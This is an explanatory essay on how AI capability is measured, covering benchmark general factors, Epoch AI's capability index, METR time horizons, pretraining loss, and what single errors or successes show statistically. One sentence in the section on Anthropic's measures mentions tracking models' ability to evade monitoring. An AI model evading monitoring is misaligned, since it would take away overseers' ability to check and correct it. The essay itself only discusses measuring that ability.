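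Whether model size and release date count as confounds depends on the question. If larger and newer models are better at most things, a single scale describes them correctly, whatever the reason. The scale is less useful for choosing between two models of the same size released in the same month, because much of its fit comes from differences in size and date.

Krakauer also mentions training data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that learns more from that text should improve at everything it covers, from law to chemistry, even if no single ability underlies those improvements. Similarly, Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or achievement, which is closer to what a model has learned.

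Developers also know the benchmarks and work to raise their scores on them. A company with more money and better engineers can improve its model in many areas at once, which produces positive correlations between benchmark scores even if each improvement takes separate work. Epoch AI notes that some developers optimise for particular benchmarks, so the index may overestimate their models.

The choice of tests matters too. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. These criteria are sensible for tracking commercial language models, but they don't produce a representative sample of everything intelligence might include. A benchmark with typed answers that a computer can check is also much easier to build than one that tests how well a system comforts a frightened child.

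The selection of AI systems probably matters even more. The index mainly compares general-purpose language models, and Epoch AI says highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own fields. If the tests included chess, protein folding and driving, and the systems tested included a chess engine, AlphaFold and a self-driving car, each of these systems would do extremely well on one test and fail nearly all the others, so the correlations between tests would fall. The strong general factor was found mainly among general-purpose language models, so we can't assume it holds for AI as a whole.

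### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. They do this because customers want models that can do many things, and the scores still rise together.

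Benchmark scores would look roughly the same whether AI systems had one general ability or many separate ones. Spearman's and Thomson's theories of human intelligence also predict roughly the same test scores as each other. With AI, though, the common cause of the scores may lie entirely outside the systems, in companies' budgets and plans.

AI systems have varied in how many tasks they can do well. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word in text from the web, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks they weren't trained for.

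Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had worked hard on coding, and its models of 2024 and 2025 were excellent at coding but not exceptional at advanced maths. In a purely deep world, the work on coding should have improved both. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy investment in training data for particular industries is possibly stronger evidence, because it would make little sense if one ability determined performance on every task. But this isn't conclusive either, because training on specialised tasks might also improve performance on many others.

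An unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for could help distinguish the two explanations. If scores on it closely followed the general dimension, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave ten AI models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use to study the mind and brain. In the first, Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The second is a search for hidden tokens that requires keeping track of which boxes are still worth opening, and the third is a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning. The results correlated positively with performance on ordinary benchmarks, but the tests also measured something the benchmarks didn't. That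 fits a mixture of the two worlds better than either extreme. But ten models is a very small sample, and the models had probably encountered many puzzles like Raven's matrices in training because the test is so well known.

A more direct test would be to train a model heavily on one skill, such as bookkeeping, and measure how much it improved at unrelated ones, such as interpreting maps. Large improvements everywhere would support the deep explanation, and improvements only in bookkeeping would support the contingent one.

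The linear model could be true whether or not the correlations between benchmarks depend on what developers choose to work on. If they do, the ranking of models would be stable only as long as developers kept working on every skill at once. If one company stopped working on images and another stopped working on coding, the correlations would weaken, and the ranking of the two companies' models would depend more on how much weight each skill received.

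### Putting humans on the scale

A scale that works for language models can fail when people are added, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found by building a version of Epoch AI's index that included human test-takers. On ARC-AGI, science and engineering graduates score about 98%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, highly educated people from other fields score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models have instead done well on GPQA Diamond and poorly on ARC-AGI.

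The index's formula can't produce both patterns, because it gives each test a single difficulty, D, for all test takers. A score above 50% means that C is greater than D, and a score below 50% means that C is less than D. The graduates' results are therefore possible only if ARC-AGI has a lower difficulty than GPQA, but a model can score above 50% on GPQA and below 50% on ARC-AGI only if GPQA has the lower difficulty.

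Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar reversal within one kind of test. People solved about 81% of Raven's matrices when the patterns were pictures, but only about 44% when they were symbols and text. The AI models generally did better with text. The two human figures come from different people and different puzzles, and only nine people took each text version, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

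The token search gives a better comparison of people and AI models. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their earlier moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them, so memory was their main problem. The AI models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures because they had trouble using information they had been given.

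In September 2026, the Policy Lab published a version of the index that gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights that set how much each ability counts towards the score. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The Lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people, late August 2026 |
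|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably ahead of average people, behind experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, advanced maths, chemistry and biology questions | Probably ahead of every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software projects and freelance jobs | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Behind people, but only older models had taken the tests |

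The result on the science axis is less impressive than it sounds. The Lab says that these benchmarks mainly test broad recall across a whole field, which is different from doing research. On one set of chemistry questions, people with doctorates in the subject scored only 43%.

The Lab tested whether four axes were better than one by estimating how well each version would predict scores left out of the data. Its measure was the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that each version assigned to the true scores. The four-axis version's total was higher by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison included both people and AI models, so it doesn't show how much the extra axes would help with AI models alone.

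The positions of people and models on the four axes are much less certain than the need for more than one axis. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes, so the Lab added two assumptions. Experts had to be at least as good as skilled non-specialists on every axis, and each new model in a family would probably improve on the one before.

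The assumption about experts is hard to justify. A chemistry professor may well be worse at visual puzzles than a good bookkeeper. By ruling this out, the Lab assumed part of a single ranking of people in a calculation that was meant to work without one. The human scores are also based on little data. A single computer science student who didn't especially like maths represents all skilled non-specialists on one set of hard maths problems, and three volunteers represent average people on a test of visual physics.

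Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis and higher on fluid intelligence than the other six did. In those four runs, the best AI models were still behind average people on fluid intelligence. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so choosing between them would require better human data.

The ten runs do give consistent results for experts. The best AI models are probably ahead of experts on the science axis and behind them on fluid intelligence, so which group ranks higher overall depends on the weight given to each axis.

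In six of the ten runs, the best models are probably ahead of average people on all three axes with recent results, which would amount to dominance on those axes. In the other four, average people are still ahead on fluid intelligence. The comparison excludes physical tasks, at which people would have a large advantage.

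## Can we say how fast AI intelligence is growing?

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI models from least to most capable, we couldn't tell from the ranking whether AI progress is accelerating, exponential or stalling. Those claims are about the size of each improvement, and a ranking gives only the order. The invented scores below put three successive models on three scales.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Progress looks |
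|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | steady |
| Second scale | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | explosive |
| Third scale | 50 | 90 | 95 | close to a wall |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, and the second is 10 raised to the power of the first. To choose between them, we need an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal differences in capability. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires a true zero. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius scale's zero is arbitrary. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody has such a scale for AI.

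### From a score to a capability

Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but we wouldn't call them 50% better. Lewis explains that there are two steps from a score to what we care about. The first is from the score to what the test measures, such as how well someone answers that kind of question, and the second is from that to being good at maths. These steps usually preserve rankings as long as each relationship is positive, but they preserve distances only if both relationships are almost exact, as they are in sprinting, where someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. Football is more typical, because running speed has real units and helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better player.

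The distances between models on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the assumption that scores rise with capability along a particular S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. If the curve were a straight line, the first gain would count more than three times as much as the second. Lewis notes that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fits the benchmark data about as well as the S-shaped curve.

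He considers this a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve mostly affects small details. The choice of benchmarks worries him more. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. But many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. By Lewis's calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The index is supposed to correct for steeper slopes, but it can only do so if old and new benchmarks measure the same ability. If the new ones favour what the new models were trained to do, some of the measured acceleration comes from the change in benchmarks.

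Lewis admits that his evidence would look the same if the acceleration were real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which allows models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures mostly cover maths and programming, so other abilities may not have accelerated. The acceleration in maths and programming scores seems well supported, but it is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

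### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in hours. A model's 50% **time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it estimates the time instead.
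2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The chance of success is σ(α(log h − log t)), where t is the human time, h is the horizon, α is the slope and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's index. With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, the odds of success are h to t, so a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

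The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all two-hour jobs, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times set the task lengths are more like new hires than experienced staff.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and finds that the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes (about 12 hours) for Opus 4.6. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the model had nearly exhausted the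 available tasks. METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, and that time horizons on the earlier plot had been doubling every four months. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

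### Why one graph curves and the other is straight

AI progress curves upwards on METR's graph but follows a nearly straight line with one bend on Epoch AI's. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same thing. The logarithm of a model's horizon, log h, plays the same role in METR's formula as capability does in Epoch AI's. If log h rises by the same amount each month, h multiplies by the same factor each month, so a straight line on Epoch AI's graph becomes an exponential curve on METR's. Lewis found that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6% of METR's tasks it completes.

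"Acceleration" also means different things on the two graphs. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before looking for acceleration, so a horizon that doubles every seven months counts as steady progress. Only faster-than-exponential growth would count as acceleration.

METR measured the human times separately, so its method did not guarantee exponential growth. Lewis suggests that the growth is exponential because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. An exam question that takes a maths student an hour might take a layperson weeks of study. If Lewis is right, the exponential trend reflects how people experience hard tasks more than how AI improves.

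He adds that if hours measured capability directly, going from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that led to Opus 4.5, since it added 426 minutes to 293. The same is true of anything that more than doubles, and few people would object to the claim that a company sold more in one year than in all its previous years together. That the claim sounds absurd for AI shows that most people don't think of capability in this way. This is a reason not to equate capability with hours, though it isn't proof.

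A logarithmic scale doesn't guarantee equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in those times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every task's length also doubles every horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time could still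 be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest workers, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

### Anthropic's measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to help set common limits on development. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half, its loss on that word is one bit, and if the probability is one quarter, the loss is two bits.

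In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company by publishing its own loss curve and discussing the measure's limits. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures that Anthropic gave for four OpenAI models, alongside scores on its own version of Epoch AI's index.

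| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 beat it on the index. The two measures therefore rank the models differently, and stretching either scale would not change its ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone who looked only at loss would have thought that OpenAI had stopped making progress in the same period that Epoch AI's index began rising faster.

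oaoage reports two further drawbacks that Anthropic sees in loss as the basis for a limit. Developers can shift the number by changing how they organise training or format the test. A limit could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Losses from different companies can't be compared directly either, only their trends.

Anthropic wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is closer to a capability profile than to a single scale. The measure of general capability still relies on an index like Epoch AI's, so the intervals between its scores depend on an assumed curve.

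### Decisions that need no scale of intelligence

People can often make decisions about AI without a measure of intelligence. If an insurer pays $20 to have a person process a claim and $4 to have an AI do it equally well, using the AI saves $16 per claim, however intelligent it is. Hours, dollars and shares of work all have equal units and a true zero. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because people already care about wages and unemployment for their own sake.

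These units solve the problem of intervals, but someone still has to choose what to count. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs. That share would probably depend on whether Anthropic counted hours, lines of code or important decisions.

Real units can also mislead when the tasks are unrepresentative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' index scores to estimate their METR horizons at 80% success. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios look more precise than they are because the estimates were converted from another measure, but conversion errors alone would be hard put to explain so large a gap. A manager deciding which jobs to hand over to AI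 would learn more from measuring its success on those jobs.

Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on more than capability. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the industry's revenue growth seemed to be speeding up because of Anthropic and might slow now that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI.

### What a ranking can support

Several claims about progress need only an agreed order and a calendar:

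- **Progress has stopped.** If new models no longer beat old ones, AI has hit a wall on any scale. A mere slowdown is different, because it depends on the size of the gains.
- **One developer is six months behind another.** This compares the dates on which the two reached the same level.
- **One advance was bigger than another that it includes.** The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-5 is larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on every scale that keeps the order. Whether GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a bigger step than GPT-4 to GPT-5 is another matter. Many people thought so, but Ho and colleagues' index made the second step about twice as large.
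- **AI help halves the time needed to build a given model.** The end point is the same with and without the help, so only the time differs.

The last of these can make sense of some claims about speed. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Taken literally, this compares different stretches of progress, so it requires an interval scale. Newsroom America described the same finding as AI possibly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress. That could mean that Anthropic now does in six months what would take a year without AI. This reading needs no scale of capability, but it does require an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic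 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Where people disagree on the order, even these claims hold only for a specific ability. For example, OpenAI's models got better at the benchmarks in Anthropic's index from GPT-4.5 to o3, but worse at predicting text.

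## What does one egregious error or one brilliant success show?

People often judge an AI system by one striking answer instead of thousands of test scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject two conclusions drawn this way. One is that a chatbot that miscounts the people in a photograph is nowhere near human intelligence. The other is that a chatbot that proves a theorem can do whatever a mathematician can.

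An egregious error is a failure on a task that almost any competent human would get right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such an error would place a system far below us if intelligence were one-dimensional. In their view, it shows only a blind spot. They limit this claim to what errors show "on their own", so they don't deny that many errors together could show more.

Alan Turing made a related point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Mathematicians had proved that for any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there are questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. Some people took this as proof that human minds are superior. Turing granted that we feel superior when a machine gets such a question wrong, but he didn't think this should count for much. People often give wrong answers too, and the "petty triumph" is over only one machine, when another might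 have answered correctly. Turing was willing to rank minds, writing that some people might be cleverer than a given machine and other machines cleverer still, but he didn't think that one failure settled the ranking.

Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, in which a working machine outputs something false. Only errors of conclusion might show how well a program reasons, but Turing expected any machine that generalises from experience to make some.

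### Why an unfamiliar design should fail in unfamiliar places

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence **familiar intelligence** and AI **strange intelligence**. The terms describe how similar an intelligence is to ours, not how good it is. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Familiarity comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence, for example, is more familiar than an octopus's. It also depends on who "we" are. Most students would find a roommate's mind more familiar than that of someone who can name the weekday of any date in the past two centuries.

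Two methods can agree on nearly every ordinary case and still give different answers in unusual ones. Suppose one person checks whether a shop is open by looking for lights in the window, and another reads the opening hours online. They agree on most days. But on a public holiday the second person wrongly concludes that the shop is open, and the first makes the same mistake when the cleaners are in at night. Both methods are good, though each mistake looks silly to someone who uses the other method.

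Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a comparison with flight, which evolved separately in different lineages, with different equipment suited to different conditions. An image classifier labels most photographs as a person would, but by a very different process. They therefore expect it to fail on some images that are easy for us, just as our vision fails on optical illusions.

This is a good reason not to be too surprised by a bizarre error. An error is evidence against a system being highly intelligent only to the extent that highly intelligent systems rarely make such errors. But the argument gives no estimate of how many bizarre errors to expect, so we can't use it to judge whether a system with fifty known blind spots is strange but capable or simply not very capable.

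Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI the strangest intelligence we have met so far. Yet language models outwardly seem much more familiar than an octopus, because they learn from human writing and converse fluently. Their fluency makes it easy to assume that their mechanisms are familiar too, so one odd blunder can seem to show that their intelligence was fake.

We can often reasonably infer a general problem from one blunder by a person. Dementia screening tests include naming a watch and recalling three words. *Using the Guttman Scale to Define and Estimate Measurement Error* found that healthy older people's results on naming a watch contained almost no measurement error, so someone who can't do it may well have a wider problem. Measurement error affected about 40% of the healthy group's results on recalling the three words, so a lapse there is much weaker evidence. An error is informative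 if capable people hardly ever make it. To interpret an AI system's error in the same way, we would need to know how often capable AI systems make it.

### What one failure shows if there is only one ability

The critic's inference is valid on a **Guttman scale**. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* explains that on such a scale, solving a question implies solving all the easier ones. Failing a question therefore implies failing all the harder ones. If recognising a strawberry is easier than proving a theorem, a system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle can't prove the theorem.

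People don't fit this pattern even on tests that measure little more than one ability. Myszkowski (2020), in *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, analysed 499 students' answers to 12 puzzles from Raven's matrices, arranged roughly from easy to hard. He counted 2,021 Guttman errors, or about four per student. A Guttman error is a pair of puzzles where a student failed the easier one and solved the harder one.

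In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that solve a hard problem can also solve an easier one. They took easy questions in maths, coding and instruction-following and extended each into a harder one that requires everything the easy one does and more. For example, one easy question asks for the number of bedrooms in two houses, and the harder version asks for the number of windows in those bedrooms. When GPT-4 Turbo, the most consistent model, got the harder question right, it had a 92.2% chance of getting the easier one right. For a small Llama 2 model, the chance was 65.5%.

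Those models are old, and more capable models were usually more consistent. But even GPT-4 Turbo's maths results are far from forming a Guttman scale. Yang and colleagues' figures imply that when it got an easier question wrong, it still had about a 78% chance of getting the harder version right, compared with 93% overall. On a Guttman scale, that chance would be zero. Many of these errors may have been random, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

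Most testers instead use probabilistic models. The simplest is Epoch AI's formula with a slope of 1, so that the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Suppose we want to know whether a system's ability is 3 or 0, and it fails a very easy item, with a difficulty of −3. A system of ability 3 would fail with probability 1/(1 + e^6), or 0.0025, and a system of ability 0 with probability 1/(1 + e^3), or 0.047. The failure is 19 times as likely if the ability is 0, which is strong evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it. Someone who had good reason to think an ability of 3 was 100 times as likely as 0 should still think it about five times as likely after the failure.

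The formula also leaves out careless mistakes, such as misreading a question, which even a brilliant student sometimes makes. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) describes a version that keeps the probability of success below 1 however able the test-taker is, and considers slip rates of up to 3%. If every test-taker slips on 2% of the items it would otherwise get right, the evidence from one failure is much weaker.

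| Assumption | Ability 3 fails | Ability 0 fails | Failure favours the weaker system by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slips | 0.25% | 4.7% | 19 to 1 |
| Slips on 2% of items | 2.2% | 6.6% | 3 to 1 |
| The item needs only a separate, unrelated ability | same chance | same chance | 1 to 1 |

In the second row, about nine in ten of the stronger system's failures are slips, so even someone who believes in a single scale can discount one error. In the third row, which is the case Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind, the failure is evidence only about the separate ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are wrong that a linear model would make a single egregious mistake enough to place a system far below us, unless the model is a Guttman scale.

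A one-ability model can treat an egregious error the same as an ordinary one. If all items have the same slope, the estimate of ability depends only on how many items a test-taker gets right. In an example by Jian and colleagues, someone who solves the first five items of a ten-item test and fails the rest has an estimated ability of 0.061. If they also miss one of the first five, the estimate falls to −0.755, whether that item is the hardest of the five or one that almost everyone gets right.

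When Jian and colleagues allow for slips and lucky guesses, missing the easiest of the five items lowers the ability estimate only from 0.068 to 0.056, while missing the hardest lowers it to −0.709. The most absurd error has the least effect because a slip is the best explanation for failing an item far below one's level.

Famous errors are also a biased sample. Suppose users try 100 of these very easy items on a system and publicise a failure without mentioning the successes. With a 2% slip rate, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure in the stronger system and a 99.9% chance in the weaker one. A reported failure is therefore only 1.1 times as likely if the system is the weaker one. Millions of people use chatbots, so a screenshot of a blunder is very weak evidence of low ability unless we know how many attempts came before it.

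All of these calculations depend on how hard the item is. Critics usually judge this by how hard it is for people, but for language models, difficulty can differ even between versions of the same question. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages? (2026)* compared MMLU exam questions in English with the same questions in six other languages. For the models, 21% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty in Spanish, and 27% did in Japanese. If translating a question can change its difficulty for a model, human failure rates are a poor guide to what should be easy for a machine.

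### What one success shows

The same arithmetic applies to successes. If a system solves an item of difficulty 3, the result favours an ability of 3 over an ability of 0 by about 10.5 to 1, because the stronger system would solve it half the time and the weaker one 4.7% of the time. If the item is a four-option multiple-choice question and a system that can't solve it guesses, the ratio falls to about 2.2 to 1.

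The answer may also have been in a system's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans? (2026)* estimates that at least 13.8% of MMLU questions are contaminated, meaning that models may have learned from them. If both systems had a 13.8% chance of having already learned the answer, solving the hard item would favour the stronger one by only about 3.2 to 1. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. The average drop is too small to suggest that most of the models' success depended on familiar wording.

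When a system combines a brilliant success with a silly error, sometimes the success is misleading. Examiners who look for cheating count Guttman errors, in which a student solves a harder question but fails an easier one, because many of them can be a sign of copying. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance (2025)* applied a similar statistic to language models' answers on medical tests. Able models mostly gave the expected pattern of answers. Weak models deviated from it more often, particularly when they had solved several questions that fewer than 20% of models got right. An uneven set of answers could come from a strange intelligence with a real strength or from a weak system that got lucky. Testing the system on new questions of the same kind would show which it is.

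If the new questions confirm that the ability is real, what it predicts about other abilities depends on how strongly they correlate with it. When scores on two abilities follow a bell curve, the best prediction for the second score is the first score times their correlation, with both scores measured in standard deviations from the average. Two abilities that each correlate at 0.8 with a general factor, and have nothing else in common, correlate at 0.64 with each other. Someone 3 standard deviations above average on one should be about 1.9 above average on the other, with less than a 1% chance of being below average. At a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is only 0.3 above average, and the chance of being below average is about 38%.

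Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that nobody should use tests of a single capacity to generalise about an AI system's overall capacities. This is too strong for comparisons between language models, whose benchmark scores correlate strongly. A model that does much better than others on science questions will probably do better at coding too. But we can't infer from that correlation how models compare with people. If all models were bad at reading maps, a model could beat most people at science and most other models at reading maps, and still read maps worse than a ten-year-old.

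### IQ tests for language models

IQ tests are misleading for AI. An IQ score compares a test-taker with other people, and in people a high score predicts good results on many other mental tasks because those abilities are correlated. Language models could already score above the human average in 2024, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this obviously didn't establish human-level AGI.

IQ tests also leave out much of what people can do. A question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help to rank people, so test designers have little use for it. Almost every healthy adult can recognise a cup from an odd angle, follow a conversation in a noisy room and remember what happened that morning. IQ tests don't measure these abilities, and while a person with an IQ of 145 nearly always has them, a machine with the same score might have none of them.

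IQ-style puzzles may not measure the same ability in a machine as in a person. A person who has never seen such puzzles has to work out the rules, while a language model may have learned from thousands of similar puzzles with their solutions. The form of the test also matters, as Haznitrama and colleagues found when they compared pictures with text. The puzzles can still help compare one model with another, but they can show how a model ranks among humans only on the puzzles themselves.

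### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain more exactly when a test designed for people is valid for a machine. They start from the fact that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a teacher can discover it with a few questions.

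Their framework has these parts:

- **X** is the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples.
- An **interpretation** f labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*.
- **F_h** is the set of interpretations that a human might have.
- A **keystone** is a smallest set of texts S such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*.

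A person who gets the whole keystone right has therefore understood the concept. The same is true of a language model if its interpretation is also in F_h. If it isn't, the model could pass the keystone and still be wrong about other texts. Mancoridis and colleagues call those mistakes **potemkins**, after the fake villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then whether they could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right, but their average potemkin rates were 0.55 for judging whether something was an example of the concept, 0.40 for producing an example and 0.40 for editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

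The first of those rates, for classification, is less bad than it looks because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error so that guessing would score 1. The models were wrong about 28% of the time. A critical post on LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling and halves all three rates. Probably only the first should be halved, because Mancoridis and colleagues mention doubling only for classification in their table of results.

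The post's better objection is that the study had no human comparison. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so one correct definition is a weak keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with the keystone, and the models then did only modestly better on further questions. They also give examples of errors that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. But they didn't give people the same tasks, so they can't say how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in models. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often, and accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly.

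Mancoridis and colleagues also had models judge their own examples in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. All these models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the point about keystones doesn't depend on them. An exam that works for people because of the kinds of mistakes people make needs new evidence before anyone relies on it for a machine.

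The word "potemkin" suggests a façade with nothing behind it, which the results don't support. A model that defines a concept correctly and classifies 72% of examples correctly has some grasp of it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used the same metaphor in a 2015 paper, comparing image classifiers to a Potemkin village because slightly altered images could fool them, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to it there too. We should be as careful about inferring no understanding from a mistake with an example as we are about inferring broad understanding from a good definition.

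### How many failures should change the verdict?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that failure on one task, or a small range of tasks, isn't evidence against general intelligence, but they don't say how many failures would count. A defender of the multidimensional account could therefore dismiss each new failure as another blind spot.

The account rules this out because it treats generality as breadth, so every kind of task a system can't do makes it less general. One blind spot hardly matters if the range is large, but hundreds of them across many parts of the range amount to a lack of general intelligence. Even a single failure is slight evidence of this lack, because it raises the chance that there are others.

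The earlier example gives rough numbers for a single ability. Suppose a system attempts 100 different items of difficulty −3, all testing that ability, with a 2% slip rate and independent results. This time the successes count as well as the failures.

| Failures out of 100 | What the results favour |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ability 3, by 32 to 1 |
| 2 | Ability 3, by 10 to 1 |
| 4 | Neither |
| 6 | Ability 0, by 9 to 1 |
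| 8 | Ability 0, by 86 to 1 |

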